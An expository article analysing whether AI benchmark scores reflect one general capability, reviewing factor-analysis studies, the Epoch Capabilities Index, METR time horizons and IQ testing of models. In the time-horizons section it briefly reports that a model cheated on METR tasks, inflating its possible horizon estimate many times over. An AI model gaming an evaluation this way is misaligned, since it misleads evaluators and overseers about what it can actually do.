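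AI benchmark scores correlate positively with one another (a "positive manifold"), as people's scores on cognitive tests do. Researchers hardly dispute this any more, but they disagree about how many factors they need to describe the scores and what the largest factor means.

### One large factor and several small ones

Zhu reviews the early work in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and identified three factors. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), which is the usual measure of its size. According to Krakauer, the factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, but Ilić and Gignac preferred to call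 it achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled acquired knowledge in people, and they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

Two later studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models that stopped taking entries in March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The two studies share most of their models, so they aren't independent evidence.

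Other researchers chose different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) looked for a general factor in ten benchmarks, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) analysed 44. Krakauer collected scores mostly from developers' own reports. Zhu used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of newer models as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 421 usable configurations, each a model at one setting (such as high or low reasoning effort), but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

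| Study | Models analysed | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Average correlation 0.73; general factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average correlation 0.64; five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor plus one factor for each benchmark |
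| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | A general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Average correlation 0.79; first component with 79.4% of the variance; one factor retained |

The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variance that the tests have in common, while Zhu's 79.4% is a share of all the variance. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five benchmarks, where even unrelated scores would give 20%. The average correlations, which range from 0.64 to 0.79, are a better comparison. They are well above the 0.45 for an 11-part human IQ test whose first component accounts for half the variance, so AI models' scores rise and fall together more than people's do.

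The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu's 12 benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the first eigenvalue is 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. The second is 0.91. One common rule keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is above 1, the variance of a single test. A stricter method, parallel analysis, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data from the same number of models and tests. Random data would rarely give a first eigenvalue above 1.79 or a second above 1.57, so both rules keep only the first factor. A third criterion, which more readily keeps factors that improve the fit, would have kept four.

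The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. If a set of benchmarks contains only one translation test, any special talent for translation looks like error, because no other test shares it. With four more translation tests, the same talent would appear as a factor. Maimon and colleagues used 44 benchmarks and a lenient rule, so they were much more likely than Zhu to find as many as eight factors. These counts don't measure the same quantity, so they don't conflict, and all of them are compatible with a large general factor.

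Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures by how well each predicted answers it hadn't been fitted to. A single general factor gave a correct answer a higher predicted probability than a wrong one 90% of the time. Adding a factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Benchmark factors without a general factor also reached 95%, but they reproduced the correlations between questions less well. Two structures that allowed the benchmark factors to correlate with each other were more flexible but reached only 73% and 77%, a sign that they had fitted noise. So the general factor is needed to explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate, and the benchmark factors help to predict which questions a particular model will get right.

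These samples are also less informative than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a small number of original models, and Kearns counts just 64 architectures among the thousands of entries. Fifty variants of one model are not fifty independent test-takers. This problem is much smaller in Zhu's sample, where the 96 configurations come from 89 distinct models.

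### Later and larger models

The general factor is hard to interpret mainly because later and larger models tend to be better at everything. Suppose two benchmarks measure skills that have nothing in common, but developers improve both skills every year. If release date accounts for half the variance in each score, the scores will correlate at 0.5, even though they are uncorrelated among models released in the same month. With twelve such benchmarks, the first principal component would explain 54% of the variance. Differences in age can similarly make unrelated skills correlate in a group of schoolchildren.

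However, date alone probably couldn't produce the correlations Zhu found. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and date accounts for half the variance in each, their correlation among models of the same date is still 0.58.

Kearns adjusted for size instead of date. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. He then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the remainders between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. But models that scored higher than predicted for their size on one task still tended to do so on others.

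Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size and that the apparent general ability is illusory, which goes further than his evidence. Size accounts for only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, so AI models of equal size must differ on it a good deal. He also reports that this factor, which has 72% of the shared variance, disappears in his preferred statistical model, leaving two large factors with 41% and 36%. But unlike the original, that statistical model both includes the number of parameters and rescales the scores to allow for the S-shaped curves. When Kearns rescaled the scores and left out the number of parameters, he got almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore broke up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size had little effect.

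In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 91.8%. This is a concern for any conclusion that depends on the exact size of these shares.

Hardy and colleagues analysed mostly the same models as Kearns and also found that the general factor closely follows size, but they consider the factor real and stable. Their interpretation seems better. A ten-year-old can do more arithmetic than a six-year-old, and the difference is real even though it goes with age. Likewise, if adding parameters really makes a model better at many tasks, adjusting for size removes some of the ability along with the confound. Whether to adjust depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to replace last year's model wants to know the full improvement, including any that comes from size, but testing whether skills belong together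 requires comparing models of similar size and date.

Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Krakauer and Zhu both adjusted for release date instead. They fitted a straight line that predicts each benchmark score from the date and analysed the differences from the line. For Krakauer's 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

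Zhu's result is less clear. Release date accounts for about half of the variance in the dominant factor, and adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points is just under the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the mark of a large date effect, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data don't show whether the effect is large or small. Zhu had also based the threshold partly on a misreading of Kearns, mistaking the change from 72% to 41% for the effect of size. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still retained exactly one factor after the adjustment.

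### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI models' benchmark scores was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, and that models have since become more specialised. He divided the models into four periods and separately analysed each period's scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share of the variance |
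|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the second period, developers mostly built larger models by the same method. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension, separating the ability to search for a solution from the ability to recall facts. But he warns that the last period has only four models, too few for a statistical test.

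The 64% figure is even weaker evidence than this warning suggests. In Krakauer's simulations with seven models, the first component explained more than 64% of the variance in about one in twenty sets of randomly shuffled scores. With four models, this would happen more often. A share of 64% is therefore only weak evidence that a general factor existed, and it can't show that the factor had weakened.

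Krakauer's firmer comparison leaves out the last period and adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Each period covers about a year at most, so release date shouldn't distort these figures much. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, for instance by training models for programming. Ceilings on the tests could be another cause. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and once several models get nearly every question right, luck and faulty questions have more influence on their order. That would lower the correlations even if the models hadn't specialised.

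Krakauer also thinks that the general factor masks specialisation. When he subtracted the first component from the scores of all 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He interprets negative correlations like these as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone could produce almost the same average. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so after it is subtracted, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. A model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must therefore have a negative one on another. If the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs.

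Among the pairs that stayed clearly positive, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. These pairs might reflect real groups of skills, but Krakauer's parallel analysis did not confirm a second component in any sample large enough to test.

Zhu's models are mostly from 2025 and 2026, after reasoning models had become common, and the first component still accounts for 79.4% of the variance. That figure isn't comparable with Krakauer's figures for single periods, because Zhu combined weak and strong models from many months. But it rules out that the general factor had disappeared by mid-2026.

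### What the general factor leaves out

A general factor can explain most of the variation in a set of scores and still leave out useful information. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. One compares the quality of professional documents and other work products, two test whether a model can use software tools to serve customers, and the fourth tests command-line tasks.

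Zhu made one set of predictions using only a model's average score on the other benchmarks, and another using its scores on three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors from four fifths of the models and predicted scores for the remaining fifth, then repeated this until every model had a prediction. The average alone accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors accounted for 80.8%. The 95% interval for the improvement in squared error (0.019 to 0.055) excludes zero. The improvement was similar on the eight other benchmarks.

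These results come from a linear method, which predicts a score by adding up weighted inputs, and a second linear method gave similar results. But when Zhu used tree methods, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions (such as whether the first factor is above a certain level), the three factors made the predictions much worse. This is only weak evidence against the linear results, because the tree methods were also less accurate with the average alone, and they tend to need a lot of data, since every question divides the models into smaller groups. Still, the advantage of using three factors is modest, because it depends on the choice of method.

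It also doesn't show that there is a separate ability to do economically useful work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the three factors may have predicted better because they gave more weight to similar tests. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a better test. Parallel analysis didn't support a separate economic factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one. But a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers also depended mainly on that factor, and more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks did.

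In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmark scores and found that the first component looked like general capability. The second distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks, which require many steps and the use of tools, but weaker at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. The two components are uncorrelated by construction, so a model's general capability doesn't help to predict its Claudiness. Two models could be equal on the first component even if one was better at operating software and the other at reading charts.

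The general factor is also a poor guide to the exact order of the best models. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by the general factor, after controlling for variables such as the contributor and the type of tuning. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the published one, but only one model from the published top 1%, which would be about 40 models, stayed in the top 1%.

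The general factor describes only how models differ, so weaknesses that most models share may hardly show up in it. Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by adapting three psychological tests designed for people. In one of them, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. Several models scored close to zero on a hard version with pictures, even though they saw a full record of their earlier moves and didn't have to remember anything. In one case, adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. The 11 people who took the test averaged 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, and their scores didn't differ significantly between pictures and text.

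People solved about 81% of the pattern puzzles with pictures in an earlier study, but only 43 or 44% of the text versions, which were made of letters and symbols. The models generally did better with text. Haznitrama and colleagues tested only ten models, mostly from 2025, and very few people, so the exact figures may not hold up. But the models' scores on the study's tests correlated positively with their scores on standard benchmarks. A general factor can therefore rank AI models fairly well even if different tasks are hard for models than for people.

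### Deep or contingent generality

Burnham also asks why there is a general dimension. It might be deep, meaning that one underlying ability improves performance on all the benchmarks, or contingent, meaning that developers improve many separate skills at the same time. Developers have good reasons to do this, since customers want a model that can program, translate and answer medical questions, and rivals publish their scores on the same benchmarks. Correlations can't distinguish these explanations, just as they couldn't distinguish a real g from Thomson's pool of independent elements.

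Researchers could test whether one general ability underlies the scores by making two copies of a model, then giving one a lot of extra training in mathematics and the other the same amount of ordinary training. They would then test both on new questions in law, translation and other subjects that the mathematics training didn't cover. If the training had raised a general ability, scores in those subjects should rise in proportion to their loadings on it. With loadings of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.6 for law, a gain of 8 points in mathematics should come with a gain of 6 in law, provided that the scores are on a standardised scale. If generality is contingent, mathematics should improve and law should stay about where it was. This experiment is much easier with AI models than with people, because models can be copied exactly.

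As with people, one failure to transfer wouldn't settle the question, because the training might not have raised general ability. Researchers could avoid this problem with a second experiment, in which they train a series of increasingly capable models, keep almost all medical text out of the training data, and supply the necessary medical facts during the test. If medical reasoning improved along with everything else, the improvement couldn't have come from developers working on medicine.

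Hardy and colleagues provide some observational evidence on both points. They estimated how size and different kinds of training relate to the general factor and to the factor specific to each benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, on the scale of their statistical model, and this relationship was very stable. Most of the specific factors hardly changed with size, but the one for a broad test of knowledge rose by 0.52. Size therefore seems to improve performance on many benchmarks at once, without developers having to work on each one.

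Specialised training had a different effect. Models trained to follow instructions scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 0.22 lower on the general factor. They also scored 1.03 lower on the factor for a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries, though that estimate was much less reliable. Models tuned for a particular domain scored almost the same on the general factor as models with only their original training (−1.16 and −1.19, relative to the same reference group). This looks like contingent generality, since developers improved the skill they were training for and little else.

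These findings are observational. People who tune a model for a domain may start with different models from people who don't, and Hardy and colleagues could control for only some of the differences. Tuning also usually involves far less computation than the original training, so heavier specialised training might transfer better. The study covers only freely downloadable models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

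The effect of size also doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. Extra parameters might improve hundreds of separate skills, much as a bigger library has more books on every subject. In this third possibility, no single ability would cause generality, but generality would still be robust because it wouldn't depend on developers choosing to improve everything. If greater size reliably improves every skill, a forecaster may not need to know whether there is one underlying ability or hundreds.

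Contingent generality would be much less dependable. Benchmark scores would keep rising together only while developers kept working on all the skills at once. If a company put most of its effort into one field, its models could move far ahead there without much change in their average score. Claudiness may be a mild example, if Anthropic cared more about agentic work than about vision, but a different design or training data could have produced the same profile.

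## Capability indices and IQ scores for AI models

Factor analysis works best when every model has been scored on the same tests, which is why Zhu had to leave out most of the configurations on the leaderboard. Comparing models on the same tests is even harder over longer periods. GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on the hardest mathematics benchmarks, and recent models get nearly everything right on the tests written for GPT-2's successors, so no single benchmark can show how far apart the old and new models are.

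A capability index tries to make models' scores comparable even when they haven't taken the same tests, by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI updates as new models appear. IQ is a much older attempt to put general ability into one number, and it has some of the same problems when applied to AI models.

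### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This is close to item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

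Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on it while model B scores 27%. The curve puts A about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and B about 1 unit below it, so the two models are about 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart, because on a steeper benchmark a smaller difference in capability produces the same difference in score.

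Suppose A also takes a harder benchmark with a slope of 1 and scores 27%. That benchmark must be 1 unit above A, which makes it 3 units harder than the first one. A new model, N, takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 5 units above B. N and B can be compared without having taken the same test because A took both benchmarks.

Real scores don't fit this neatly, and nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores because these would have had too few connections to the rest.

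The fit leaves the scale's zero and unit arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because with other anchors the two models could have scored 0 and 1.

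According to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The record changed companies 12 times in that period. Models with similar scores are hard to rank, though. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier, a score of 144.6, but their 90% intervals overlap (145.3 to 148.5 and 142.6 to 147.3). Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, so an old model's score can change by a few points.

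### Where one number falls short

Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which use the same scale as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse on other benchmarks.

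Ho and colleagues described each model with a single number to see whether the simplest method would give useful results, though they don't believe one number can describe a model fully. The method did fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variance. But the same scores had helped to set the curves, so this figure measures how well the equation fits known results, not how well it would forecast new ones.

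The errors also had a pattern that looks like Burnham's "Claudiness". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while on a benchmark with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

The choice of benchmarks implicitly determines how much each ability counts towards a model's score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can further distort scores by training for particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models do this more aggressively, in which case the gap between these models and the best commercial ones is larger than it looks.

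A single score per model also hides how much reasoning effort the model used. On the index published by Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard Zhu used, effort makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's model 57 at the highest reasoning effort and 43 at the lowest. When the model came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 53 at the highest effort. The company has since changed its index, which probably explains the difference, but comparing the 57 with an older model's score from September would mix two scales. Globaia stopped using this index for its long-run chart because the new version covered only the newest models. Epoch's joint fit handles such changes better because it re-estimates old and new models on one scale.

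### Order and distance

Epoch describes the scale of its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He accepts that such indices put models in roughly the right order but denies that they measure how far apart the models are.

His first reason is that the distances depend on the curve Epoch assumed. On the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes about 1 unit of capability and going from 88% to 98% takes about 1.9. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0 and 100%, the step from 88% to 98% would be less than half as large as the step from 27% to 50%. The data can't easily show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried both, and Lewis notes the two fitted almost equally well, accounting for 86.4%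 and 86.8% of the variance.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because another reasonable curve would change the gap between two neighbouring models but not the overall pattern. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar graph, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97.

He worries more about how people choose benchmarks. Researchers write new ones to separate the best current models from each other, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. The equation can distinguish a better model from an easier benchmark only because it assumes that the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape, apart from position and steepness. If each curve can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

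This matters most for claims that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar change at about the same time, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their original scale. Developers released the first reasoning models later that year, and these soon held all the records. But many new benchmarks also appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best.

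Suppose a capability index weights reasoning and translation equally, and every year the best models gain 2 units in reasoning and nothing in translation. The index rises by 1 unit a year. If researchers then write so many reasoning benchmarks that reasoning gets 90% of the weight, the index rises by 1.8 units a year. Measured progress is 80% faster, although the models are improving at the same rate as before.

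Lewis has some evidence that something like this happened. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks may be better at distinguishing models, and the fit may have correctly accounted for that. Ho and colleagues are also cautious about their own result, because their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data where progress never sped up.

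The best reply to Lewis is that no scale has spacing that was proven in advance. A commenter on his essay points out that this was true even of temperature, because different kinds of thermometer can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Physicists settled on a scale that made the laws of heat simple. Epoch's scale has a little support of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, although their fit used no information about computation. A model's capability score also predicts the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Neither relationship would be likely to be a straight line if the scale's spacing were completely arbitrary.

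That is a good defence of the scale as a rough guide, but a weaker defence of the claim that progress has accelerated. A line can look straight over several years and still contain a bend caused by changes in the benchmarks. Some claims about speed don't depend on how the scale is spaced. If one company took two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took one year, the second was faster however anybody stretches the scale. But the world's best models pass each level for the first time only once, so showing that they have accelerated requires comparing the distance between two low levels with the distance between two higher ones, a comparison Lewis distrusts.

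A newer claim has the same weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it found that the company's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. Globaia's summary gives the ratio of these rates as 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's overall estimate, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, also drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to that evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

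### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists models by another single number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. The tasks come mainly from software engineering and AI research.

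The equation resembles Epoch's:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. METR pays people to do the tasks and times them, so it doesn't have to infer a task's difficulty from the models' scores. The results seem fairly stable when the tasks change. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

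Time horizons and the ECI mostly describe the same progress in different units, though their graphs have very different shapes. Since September 2024, the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, while the time horizon has risen in a steepening curve. Ho and colleagues used data on models with both scores to fit a formula for the time horizon in minutes: horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58). C is capability on their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, compared with 150 on the ECI.

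| Model | Estimated capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in capability, but only 15% of the way in time horizon, measured in minutes. According to a simpler rule from Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the published index went with roughly one doubling of the horizon at the time of the launch. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months and grow sevenfold every year.

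Lewis thinks neither graph has the right shape, and he shows the problem with treating hours as units of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. By this measure, a single update added more capability (426 minutes) than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Any quantity that keeps doubling behaves this way, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

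Lewis suggests that the exponential shape comes from people rather than machines, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication table can answer a question from it in a second, while a child who is still learning it might take a minute. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour, but that doesn't make the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If difficulty works like this, steady progress by AI models will look exponential when measured by how long people need for the same tasks.

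The time horizon can be defended on the grounds that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that handles tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. That is a reasonable argument about economic value, but economic value is only loosely linked to capability. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up when they used AI. Lewis would rather track economic measures such as revenue and employment directly, but those trends are no safer to extrapolate. One commenter replied that, on its current path, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

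The time horizon has also become very imprecise for the best models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and it is running out of hard ones. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

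Fitting one curve to very different tasks can lower a model's score when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks. When researchers changed those failures to successes in the data, its horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the curve steeper, so it fell below 50% at a shorter task length.

Cheating also makes the estimates less reliable. According to Metavert, METR announced in June 2026 that it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The right scoring rule depends on what the number is for. An employer who wants the work done properly should count cheating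 as failure, while someone worried about what the model can break into might be more interested in how it cheated.

### Putting people on the same scale

Both numbers rank AI models only against each other, although METR uses people to time its tasks. In 2026, a group of researchers tried to add people to Epoch's index as test-takers. They collected human results on the same benchmarks and sorted the people into nine groups, from the average person to committees of experts.

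Epoch's equation could not fit the scores of both people and AI models on a single scale. Most people get almost everything right on abstract picture puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. If a person scores above 50% on the puzzles and below 50% on the science questions, the equation has to give the puzzles a lower difficulty than the science questions, but a model with the reverse results requires the opposite. To rank people and models together, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

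The researchers then tried a version with four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. In this version, each benchmark depends on the four abilities to different degrees, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They computed the four abilities from the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most exclusively.

| Axis | Typical tests | The best AI models in summer 2026 |
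|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract picture puzzles | Above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics; hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks, such as repairing software | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Simple science and reading questions | Below people, but no recent model took these tests |

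The four-axis version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than a single axis did, by about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on their measure of predictive accuracy. Part of this gap arose because the data included people, so a single axis had to describe both people who find the puzzles easy and models that find them hard. The result is therefore strong evidence that people and AI models don't fit on one axis, but weaker evidence about whether AI models alone do. The large general factor in the AI models' scores suggests that one axis roughly fits them.

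The details are also uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, so repeated runs produced different sets of axes that fitted the data equally well. They had to add assumptions, for instance that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that a company's next model is probably better than its last. Even then, only six of ten runs gave matching positions for the human groups. In the other four, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

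A high score on the science axis also doesn't show that a model can do science. On one set of graduate-level questions, the best model scores 95%, experts score 81%, and skilled generalists score 22%, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups on this axis, including models that were no use as research scientists. The researchers think these benchmarks mostly reward broad recall. A model trained on text from every field has an advantage over people, who know a great deal about one field and little about the others.

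### Human IQ tests for AI models

Giving a model a human IQ test seems like a simpler way to compare it with people because it needs no new statistics. The makers of a traditional test rank a person's number of correct answers against the results of a large sample of people, then convert that rank into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84% of the sample gets an IQ of 115, and someone who beats 98% gets about 130. A researcher can count a model's correct answers and look up the matching IQ in the test's conversion table.

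An IQ score accurately ranks a model against people on the questions it was given. A model with an IQ of 130 answered more of them correctly than about 98% of people would. But the score depends heavily on how the researcher presents the test. Haznitrama and colleagues found that people do much better on pattern puzzles with pictures, while models generally do better with text. If a model reads the puzzles as text but is scored against people who saw pictures, it has not taken the same test as they did. If it takes the picture version, its score may depend more on how well it processes images than on how well it reasons.

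Lewis draws a parallel with a blind person who takes a standard IQ test without any help. It would be absurd to conclude from a score of zero that they had a severe mental disability. But so many jobs require sight that a score of zero on visual tasks is still informative. Whether to let a model use text depends on whether the researcher wants to know how well it reasons or what work requiring sight it could do in place of a person.

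Models are also trained on a great deal of the internet, including IQ puzzles, their answers and explanations of how to solve them. A model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, as GPT-4 probably did with some false-belief tasks. Writing new questions removes this problem, and comparing a model's scores on new and published questions shows roughly how much memorization helped.

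Even when the questions are new, a developer can train a model on thousands of puzzles of the same type. The model would then solve the new puzzles without having seen them before. But IQ tests use such puzzles because doing well on them is a good sign that someone who hasn't practised them much will cope with other unfamiliar problems. A person who had done nothing but pattern puzzles for ten years would also get an inflated IQ score. Legg and Hutter worried about this weakness in human tests.

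Some parts of human test batteries are meaningless when given to AI models. One common task is to repeat a list of digits, and most people can manage about seven. GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, so it has room for a list thousands of times as long. The length of the list a person can repeat correlates weakly with general intelligence, but a model's limit mainly reflects a design decision about how much text it can hold. Speed tests have the same defect, because a company can double a model's speed by giving it more hardware, which doesn't make it more intelligent.

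An IQ score is therefore unlikely to measure the same thing in a model as in a person, the condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Lewis expects that IQ tests would still separate strong models from weak ones somewhat, but much less well than they separate people. Researchers could check this by testing many models and seeing whether their IQs predict how well they do at other work. If so, the test could be used to rank models, much like any other benchmark.

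A model with an IQ of 120 wouldn't be equivalent to a person with an IQ of 120. An employer who hires that person can assume many things the test didn't measure, such as that they will remember next week what they learned today. GPT-5, by contrast, scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. A single score supports such assumptions about people because human minds are built alike, which test-makers can take for granted.

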